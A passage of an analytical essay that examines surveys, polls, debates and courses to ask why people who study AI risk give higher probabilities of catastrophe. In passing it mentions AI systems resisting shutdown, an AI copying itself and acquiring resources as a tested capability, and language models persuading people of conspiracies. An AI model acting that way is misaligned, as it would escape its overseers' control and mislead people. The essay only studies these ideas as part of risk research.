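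The learning explanation doesn't easily account for this. If an hour of good arguments raised newcomers' estimates by 12 points, people who had encountered those arguments over several years should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect of a talk fades, or people later read objections that undo it.

The choice to attend may also have hidden a real association. A newcomer who attends an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably more worried than most newcomers, while someone who knows the subject well might come for other reasons, including to disagree.

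Carlsmith's point about predictable changes of mind applies here too. Suppose a newcomer to a similar talk knows that nine of fifteen people like her raised their estimates and none lowered them. If she expects her own estimate to rise by 12 points on average, she should either raise it before she goes or conclude that the talk would leave her about 12 points too worried.

### A five-minute text for AI experts

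A comparison group would solve some of these problems, and Field included one in the survey of AI experts. The survey software randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts:

- an excerpt on the danger of misaligned AI by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook
- part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about technological risks, which is mostly about other technologies
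- a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, and 87 completed this stage. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

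Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews that a short text doesn't easily shift. Some of the experts' comments support this. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from data points, and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But with about 22 people per text, the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

The smallest difference that such an experiment would detect four times out of five is about

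2.8 × *s* × √(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>),

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two groups and *s* is the standard deviation of people's changes. Field gives the standard deviation of the first answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, which is 1.19 on the five-point scale. If first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, *s* would be about 0.75. Comparing one risk text with the control would then reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 points. Combining all three risk texts would lower this to about 0.5.

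Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on the same statement. The experiment would therefore probably have detected a text's effect if it closed a third of that gap, but could easily have missed an effect that closed a tenth.

### Headlines and articles for the public

Larger experiments on the public have found smaller effects than Field could have detected. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk from AI, each with a short lead text. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

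The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. An average rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up by one point. Field would have needed about 140 experts per text, instead of 22, to reliably detect an effect of that size.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that exposure can cause worry, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe probabilities. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe that will almost certainly not happen. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that the question might mix likelihood with impact. When they used a ten-point scale instead, the effect was no longer significant after they corrected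 for the number of hypotheses tested.

A headline and a few lines of text also have little room for an argument. Participants may have taken the headlines as a sign that serious people were worried, which is closer to socialization than to learning. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause *immediate* harms by 0.18 points, as one would expect if they partly made people gloomier about AI in general. The effect on immediate harms was weaker in the third experiment.

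Longer texts don't necessarily change people's views about catastrophe more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American volunteers a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. They analysed the answers of the 97 people who passed a comprehension test.

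These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on the questions about humans losing control of AI, which are closest to the case for catastrophe. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading to avoid repetition, which could have obscured a change. But a person can also come to think less of AI without accepting that it might escape human control.

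People can also accept that a risk exists without wanting to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least able to mobilise the public, well behind jobs and children. We can infer little from this about whether the messages changed anyone's probability estimate.

### Single arguments, with and without objections

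Few studies collect numerical probabilities both before and after people encounter an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that AI Impacts ran with about 570 Americans in 2024. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

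In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. The large share of changes in both directions suggests that many were noise. It is hard, for instance, to pick the same number twice on a slider. In the Harvard audience, 33% moved up and only 7% moved down, so noise probably explains little of the rise there.

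One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was presented as being about a threat to humanity but said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It raised estimates less than most of the others, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that people may have found it a good argument about music. Ratings of how compelling an argument is are therefore a poor measure of how much it changes estimates.

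Adding counterarguments seems to have had a much larger effect. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Later polls left out the counterarguments, and estimates rose on average. These were different polls, and the first was small, but AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the difference. A commenter called the reversal embarrassing and suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might make estimates rise again.

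At Harvard, by contrast, the audience heard counterarguments too, and none of the people with little familiarity became less worried. Soares spoke first and could answer each objection as it came up. Whether people hear a reply, and who gives it, may matter as much as whether they hear an objection.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". The median participant had started at 11%, so anyone who moved towards the experts' figure would usually have lowered their estimate. This is slight evidence that people defer to experts, which can lower estimates as well as raise them. If AI Impacts divided participants evenly, about 45 saw each argument, so the ranking of any single argument is uncertain.

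Research on conspiracy theories gives a clearer idea of whether people respond to reasons or just to being told something. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system that tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell much less when the system was told to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its replies but did not detectably change how much belief fell, which was still about 14 points.

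So evidence and argument can change minds quickly, as the learning explanation requires, but false claims can too. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes similar conversations in which an AI system argued for a theory that the participant was unsure about. In a second conversation, an AI system corrected the false claims. A rise in people's estimates after a talk on AI risk therefore doesn't show that the talk was right.

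### Conversations with 97 researchers

A conversation, unlike a lecture or article, can respond to a person's particular doubts. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and asked what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or restricted.

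Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that 58 researchers answered a question about whether they had changed their minds on anything during the interview. Of these, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The share for the whole group is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. Gates also began asking the question only in later interviews. If none of the other 39 researchers changed their minds, the share was 25%.

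Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to take new action in their work. None of the 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in working on AI alignment. Even if the interview had no lasting effect on anyone who didn't reply or whom Gates didn't email, it affected 43% of the 97.

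This is the best evidence here that a short exposure can matter months later. People who said they had changed their minds at the time were also more likely to report a lasting effect, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 who answered both questions. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so excitement about ChatGPT can't explain the answers.

But the follow-up question was only whether the interview had "a lasting effect on your beliefs". A researcher who had become less worried could also say yes, as could one who now expected human-level AI sooner but thought it would be safe. Gates didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, and people may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that the conversation had made no difference. Some researchers added optional comments, which convinced Gates that many of them meant something substantial by their answers.

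Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic to the two arguments. Gates calls this association weak but fairly robust, which is consistent with the small gap in the ESPAI. The interview may have had more lasting effects on people who were new to the subject, as at Harvard, but Gates found it hard to tell. Neither sympathy for the arguments nor expectations about when human-level AI would arrive predicted who would report a lasting effect.

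People who thought human-level AI would never arrive rarely said they had changed their minds. But of the 30 who said it wouldn't happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Gates checked four of these cases, and in each the researcher said it would never happen before giving a date. Some people may therefore revise a view while talking without thinking of it as a change of mind.

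In notes accompanying *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warns against treating researchers as a crowd of easily influenced young people. Gates thinks that older people with established careers have more developed views of the world, and that changing their minds takes a careful individual conversation. This might help explain why Field's short texts had so little effect. It also means that people who join the field young may be easier to influence, whether by good arguments or by friends.

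### A summer course

Courses are closer to what people mean by studying AI risk. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a ten-week programme that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, ran mostly for undergraduates. It covered machine learning, deep learning and safety, with only about two weeks on safety. Of those who finished, 78% reported spending more than 20 hours a week on the programme. Students also read conceptual work such as Carlsmith's report and had to respond to it critically.

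At the end of the course, 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. All the graduates completed the anonymous survey, which they had to do to receive their final stipends. Another 41 students had dropped out. If the course changed no dropout's mind, 42% of all those who started came to see the problem as more important.

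Woodside, who managed the programme, thinks clearer warnings about the workload would have prevented many of the departures, so the dropouts weren't necessarily unconvinced. The graduates are still an unusual group, because the organisers advertised mainly through forums and groups connected with AI safety and effective altruism.

"More important" also need not mean "more likely to end in catastrophe". A student might have learned how few people work on the problem and decided it deserved more attention without thinking catastrophe any more likely. The materials probably leaned towards worry. Woodside regretted not including more counterarguments and would have added some by Grace. With those readings, fewer than 44 students might have come to see the problem as more important, or the same 44 might have had better reasons for doing so.

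### From an hour to several years

Short exposure changes some people's estimates, so self-selection is unlikely to fully explain the link between study time and stated probability. But the effect of one hour can't be multiplied by the number of hours in a career. If every hour had the same effect as a newcomer's first, anyone who began at 50% would reach 100% by the fifth hour, and at Harvard, people who already knew the arguments moved less.

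How long the effect lasts also matters. Suppose a talk raises someone's estimate by 12 points, and half of any increase fades each month. After six months without another talk, less than a fifth of a point is left. If she attends an equally effective talk every month, her estimate eventually stays between 12 and 24 points above where it began. She would seem to have learned a great deal, but her estimate would fall back if she left the field. Measurements taken on the day of a talk can't distinguish this from lasting learning, and Gates's follow-up didn't include a numerical estimate.

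Another difference is that somebody else chooses what participants read in a short study, while people who study the subject for years choose their own reading, colleagues and jobs. AI Impacts' polls suggest that estimates can move in either direction depending on whether objections come with the argument, so the effect of long study probably depends on which objections people find. An hour-long event can't measure that effect, or the influence of friends people make over those years.

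Courses could come closer to measuring the effect of study. More than 450 people applied to Woodside's programme, and it admitted just over 100. If the organisers had chosen at random among suitable applicants, they could have measured the effect of offering people a summer of study. They would have needed to ask all of these applicants, including those they turned away and those who dropped out, for a probability of catastrophe before the course and a year later, and then compare the change among those offered a place with the change among those turned away. This comparison would still not have separated the effect of the readings from the effect of spending time with the other people on the course.

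## Do estimates change after weeks of structured argument?

The people who became more worried at the Harvard talk or on the summer course had chosen to attend. A stricter test of the learning explanation is to pay people from outside the AI safety community to study the case for weeks and argue about it with specialists. If the arguments are good, these people should become clearly more worried. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 and again in 2023, and the outsiders' estimates hardly changed either time.

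### Four months of debate in 2022

The first attempt to test this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. The superforecasters are good test subjects because they had a record of careful judgment and were not chosen for their views on AI.

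The tournament's well-known median estimates for extinction through AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

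The superforecasters didn't dismiss the risk from AI. The forum post *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, they considered nuclear weapons the most likely cause, at 4%.

After four months of discussion, neither side had "materially moved the other's views", according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought instead of methodically weighing the same evidence, and that they did so more freely on long-range questions, where no result would arrive to show they were wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range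 forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These believers also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The first piece of evidence is weak because someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems should give low short-range and high long-range estimates, however carefully they reason. The second is harder to dismiss, and it resembles Bensinger's mistaken prediction about safety researchers in 2017. But a confirmation bias on distant questions would also protect the superforecasters' low estimates, since their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon either.

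Others thought the debate itself was poor. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction. He doubted that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was enough to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem that teams commented less as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022".

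### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their second study partly to test these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and covered only AI.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. All of them had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and expected all of them to put the risk above 10%.

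Before the discussions, the sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on advanced AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other texts the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The organisers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, so nobody earned more by changing their mind or by refusing to.

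| Group | Median hours | Median estimate, before | Median estimate, after | Mean estimate, before | Mean estimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly, as either human extinction or at least a million years with fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output. A future in which machines permanently rule a large and prosperous human population would not count.

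The gap between the concerned group's median estimate and the sceptics' shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and almost all of the movement came from the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell.

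The arguments don't seem to have caused much of the fall in the concerned side's estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying much more attention to AI. Three of the six who lowered their estimates gave the political response as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another cited learning more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. This is the only stated reason that clearly looks like learning from evidence about the risk.

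The news also makes the sceptics' result harder to interpret, because the study had no comparison group that followed events without debating. If the political response alone would have cut the sceptics' estimates by a fifth, as it might have done to the other side's, their median would have fallen to 0.08%. The arguments would then have had to raise it by half to reach 0.12%.

Percentage points also greatly exaggerate the contrast with the Harvard newcomers, whose estimates rose by 12 points on average after an hour. Someone who moves from 50% to 62% multiplies their odds by about 1.6. The same multiplication would take a sceptic from 0.10% to only 0.16%. Measured in odds, the sceptics still moved less in 80 hours than the newcomers did in one.

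Even so, a strong set of arguments should move estimates far more than this. Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to appear if the danger is real, would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to about 3%. The median sceptic evidently found nothing nearly that persuasive in the reading or the calls.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

The groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The table below gives their medians on several other questions.

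| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

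Both sides expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon such systems would far surpass people in everything that matters, how often the systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do great harm.

The two sides also disagreed about how hard it is to kill everyone. The sceptics thought AI was about eight times as likely to kill most of humanity as to cause an existential catastrophe. But they and the other side were still far apart on the chance of AI killing most of humanity, so the difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the dispute.

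Rosenberg and colleagues take the similar answers about the next 1,000 years as evidence that the groups differ largely over timing. But the 1,000-year question also covers milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low average well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the period, between 2% and 3% would fall before 2100, about twenty times the probability they gave to an existential catastrophe by then. The sceptics must therefore expect most of the danger to come after 2100, to take a milder form, or both.

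Participants also looked for *cruxes*, events whose outcome by 2030 would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because it would demonstrate what they had heard only as theory, while years of progress without one would make the concerned participants less worried.

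Yet even this crux would probably close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 to 21.5 points for a typical pair of opponents. Part of the reason is Carlsmith's rule about predictable changes of mind, which implies that a person at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. No foreseeable event can therefore have a large *expected* effect on their estimate. A sceptic can still respond quite strongly to evidence. For example, someone at 1% who gives an event a 20% chance might go to 3.4% if it happens and 0.4% if it doesn't.

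Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person on either side said it would make little difference to their estimate whether AI sped up American economic growth by 2030, or wrote academic articles and popular apps on its own. If they are right, AI could progress a great deal without bringing the two sides much closer together.

### Superforecasters read Carlsmith's report

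Debate mixes arguments with personal contact, so reviewing a written case is in some ways a cleaner test of learning. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers gave their own forecasts on the questions he had answered. They also predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

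The project was a review meant to collect forecasts and criticism. The forecasts show what readers believed after reading a long and careful statement of the case. Measuring how much the report changed their views would also require the forecasts they would have made without it.

Asking about each step separately still has an advantage over asking only for a total, because it can reveal disagreement spread across the whole argument. A reader who halves Carlsmith's probabilities for just three steps (the difficulty of building safe systems, trillion-dollar harm and permanent loss of power) ends up at 0.6% instead of 5%, though none of the three disagreements is dramatic. If sceptics and believers differ in this way, a debate aimed at finding one decisive crux will fail even when both sides argue well, and answering any single objection will barely change the total.

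### How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing near-term accuracy*, the institute's report on them, found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

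The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. They predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This gives the superforecasters a reason to revise their estimates of extinction risk. In the tournament, they more than quadrupled these estimates on the assumption that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. A superforecaster at the median of 0.38% would then go above 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%. By Carlsmith's rule, the superforecasters should have given that assumption at most a 25% chance, so any who now think arrival by 2070 is very likely should be considerably more worried than in 2022. The experts should then presumably raise their estimates too, and faster progress alone wouldn't show which group was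 right about the danger.

Superforecasters and specialists scored equally overall, so their track records also don't justify dismissing the superforecasters as failing to understand the subject or the specialists as alarmists with poor judgment. And a forecaster can be good at predicting benchmark scores three years ahead without being good at predicting extinction.

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, again asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute reports the median expert forecast for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical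 tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is thus five times as high in the rapid world. In 2022, the AI experts' estimate for this kind of catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. So different assumptions about the speed of progress could produce a gap about that large, even between people who agree about how dangerous each world would be. The forecasters also still disagreed about how society would respond, as the two sides had in 2023. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

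Superforecasters were somewhat more worried than the experts about the smaller AI disaster in the same survey, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The latest medians therefore don't suggest that superforecasters are simply less worried about AI. The public, who have presumably studied AI least, were the least worried, with a median of 35%, half the superforecasters'. That fits the association between study time and worry, but the experts were not the most worried. Forecasting skill may matter more than time spent on AI when the event is a large accident or cyberattack, for which forecasters have many precedents.

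### Were the arguments weak, or did the sceptics resist them?

The sceptics may have changed their minds so little because the case for catastrophe is unconvincing to capable people who have no prior attachment to it, or because these particular people didn't engage with it properly.

The first reading fits the effort the sceptics made. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the sceptics could describe the opposing case well. When the organisers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' summary of the concerned view closely matched the concerned participants' own. Both included the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress and instrumental convergence. One sceptic, writing as an exasperated opponent, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

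The sceptics also objected on principle to predictions that depend on a long chain of reasoning about vague concepts. Such predictions have often been wrong, so the sceptics gave these arguments little weight until somebody demonstrated the danger in a real system. This habit may help make superforecasters accurate. But most of the evidence for their accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and that accuracy may not carry over to forecasts about an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

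On the second interpretation, the sceptics understood the arguments, but their starting assumptions determined their estimates. They tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a lifetime very unlikely. The concerned forecasters started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. Both sides could appeal to history, and evidence about AI cannot settle which precedent a forecaster should use. Someone who expects slow change can therefore read a hundred hours of argument and only slightly adjust an estimate of 0.10%.

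The underestimates of AI progress are some evidence that the superforecasters relied too heavily on the assumption that change would be slow. Participants may also have studied less than the eighty hours suggests, since that total included time spent forecasting dozens of short-range questions. People can also summarise an argument accurately without understanding it deeply. In comments after the project, some participants said that the other side had misunderstood their arguments. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, while one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

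Selection also favours the second reading. The organisers recruited sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1% in the tournament, which excluded anyone the earlier debate had persuaded. Some forecasters who found the case convincing may also have left for AI safety work before 2022. The tournament largely avoids the first problem, since it didn't choose superforecasters for their scepticism, and its result was much the same. But its participants had to divide their time among many other risks. The two studies have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is less likely to explain both results.

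On either reading, the sceptics still cared about the danger. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many thought their own estimates worryingly high. The arguments may have convinced them that the problem deserves attention, even though they still thought a catastrophe unlikely. Woodside's survey asked whether people had come to see AI safety as more important, and by that measure the arguments might have succeeded with the sceptics.

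### What each explanation would have predicted

The simplest form of the learning explanation predicts that capable outsiders who study the arguments will become much more worried. The sceptics' estimates did not rise from 0.10% to a few percent, which would have been strong evidence for it, particularly if they had named the arguments as the reason and people who only followed the news had not changed. The results are still consistent with a more modest version, in which the arguments persuade people who already find the starting assumptions plausible. Woodside's students, who had applied for their course, may have been such people.

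The institute found little change on either side, which is roughly what self-selection predicts. The result would be stronger evidence for self-selection if undecided people chosen at random had taken the sceptics' place, because people who have already defended a position for months have an extra reason to keep it. Self-selection alone still doesn't easily explain the changes after short talks and interviews.

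The best evidence that socialization shapes estimates would have been shifts in both directions that depended on the partner. Sceptics who liked or trusted their opponents would have moved further than sceptics who heard the same arguments from opponents they didn't like or trust. The overall lack of convergence counts against the idea that contact with worried people is enough to make someone worried. But a fortnightly call with an opponent is very different from joining a community, which brings friendships, jobs and shared reading.

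The search for cruxes produced better evidence that the group people belong to matters. Both the sceptics and the concerned expected to learn more from a change of mind among their own peers than from most other events they considered. For the sceptics, that event was superforecasters as a group changing their views on AI risk by 2030. For the concerned, it was highly respected alignment researchers changing theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably treat such a shift as a sign of surprising new information, though they can't rule out simple deference to peers.

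## Which came first, the worry or the study?

Weeks of structured debate hardly changed the views of people who had already made up their minds, but the worried side must have become worried at some point. This happened before they began studying AI risk if the self-selection explanation is right, and afterwards if either of the other two is.

Ideally, researchers would ask people for their probability of catastrophe every year, starting before they had heard of AI risk and continuing even if they lost interest. Nobody seems to have published such a record. The closest substitutes are surveys of effective altruists, many of whom join the movement because of global poverty and only later take an interest in AI.

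### The same people two years apart

Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, matched the responses of 184 people who took the EA survey in both 2015 and 2017. Between the two surveys, 36 people came to see AI as a "top" or "near top" cause, and 7 stopped seeing it that way. If moves in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about once in 100,000 times. Because the same people answered both surveys, the arrival of worried newcomers can't explain the change.

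The result is weaker for the single top cause. AI became the top cause for 24 people and lost that place for 13, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

The counts also depend on where people started, because only someone who rated AI highly in 2015 could stop doing so. If a third of the 184 people did, then 11% of them stopped, while 29% of the others started. Careless answers alone might make the two rates equal, but the rates would be equal only if about 30 people had rated AI highly in 2015. That figure is probably too low, since close to half of those who joined by 2013 rated AI highly in 2017.

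Attrition is harder to rule out. The original group would have had no net shift towards AI only if the people missing from the second survey had made 29 more moves away from AI than towards it. How plausible that is depends on how many people are missing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that about 60% of effective altruists are still involved after four to five years. Matching email addresses gave an estimate of only 16%, probably partly because people change addresses.

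If the 184 were 60% of the original group, about 123 people are missing, and a net 24% of them would have had to turn away from AI. If the 184 were only 16%, about 966 are missing, and a net 3% would be enough. But many of the 966 would still be in the movement and using a new address, and they have no obvious reason to differ from the people Hurford and Barnett could match.

As with Woodside's students, people can give AI safety a higher priority without thinking catastrophe is more likely. So the panel shows that people already in the movement became more concerned with AI, but not whether, or by how much, their probability estimates rose.

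### Changing causes or changing company

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, a much larger group recalled how their priorities had changed. Of the 1,944 respondents, 42% said they now prioritised a different cause from when they joined effective altruism. Most of those who switched had moved away from global poverty, and just over half of them now favoured the long-term future, a category that includes AI risk.

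Of the people who chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause, 55% had switched causes since joining the movement. The other 45% presumably joined with roughly their present view. This suggests that selection and later change were both common, though some of the 55% may only have moved from one long-term cause to another. These figures also exclude people who left the movement.

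A researcher on the *EA Survey 2018 Series* explained how people leaving the movement could distort such figures. Causes concerned with the long-term future have more status in the movement, and some members think that people who support other causes don't really understand effective altruism. People who favour other causes may therefore leave more often. The researcher knew many people who talked about leaving for this reason, but none who had left.

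Time in the movement seems to matter less than how involved people are. In the 2018 data, the date someone first heard of effective altruism made little difference to their view of AI once the researchers accounted for other factors, including membership of LessWrong and the movement's forum. *EA Survey 2024*, by Pedersen and Moss, asked people how they would divide the movement's resources. Highly engaged respondents gave an average of 38.9% to long-term causes, and less engaged respondents gave 29.7%. The year a person joined had no substantial effect of its own.

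This pattern fits socialization, because members influence one another through forums and friendships, but they also encounter the arguments there. Adjusting for involvement can also hide a real effect of time. If five years in the movement lead someone to join a forum, and the forum makes them worried, the analysis will attribute the worry to the forum and not to the five years.

### What entrants wanted before they enrolled

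AI safety courses collect applications, so their organisers know something about applicants' views before the course begins. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* follows the 342 people admitted to an introductory course that year. By early 2024, 123 of them were working roughly full time on AI safety.

| Position when they applied | People later working on AI safety |
|---|---|
| Already working on it | 18 |
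| Wanted to work on it | 85 |
| Expressed no interest in such a career | 20 |

About five in six of these people had therefore chosen the field before they took the course. BlueDot thinks that most of the other 20 would not be working on AI safety without it. BlueDot was assessing its own impact, but it could compare participants' earlier plans with what they later did, so it didn't have to rely only on their praise for the course.

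These figures are strong evidence of selection into the course, but weak evidence about what caused the worry. People who apply for a course on AI alignment have usually read or heard something about the subject already, which may have made them worried. The application form asked about career plans, not the probability of catastrophe. The Harvard audience is one of the few groups that gave a probability beforehand. Its median was 40–60%, but many members already knew the subject well.

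*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* shows, in public data from the 2022 ESPAI, that researchers who had thought more about HLMI, or about its effects on society, were more likely to see a serious risk of catastrophe. The 2023 round shows the same association, but neither round shows whether the concern or the thinking came first.

Better evidence may exist in unpublished surveys. In the comments on that analysis, an organiser of Alignment Jams, events on AI safety research, offered to share several. One measured attitudes before and after an event. In another, 70 people answered in-depth questions about the arguments for AI risk or, in the organiser's words, "what converted you".

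### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known changes of mind were those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which took place in public in 2023. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. None of the three was known for warning about extinction when they received it.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He explained to MIT Technology Review that for decades he had expected neural networks to improve by becoming more like the brain, but now suspected that they already had a better way of learning. Large language models held far more knowledge than any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain, and identical copies of a network could instantly share what each had learned.

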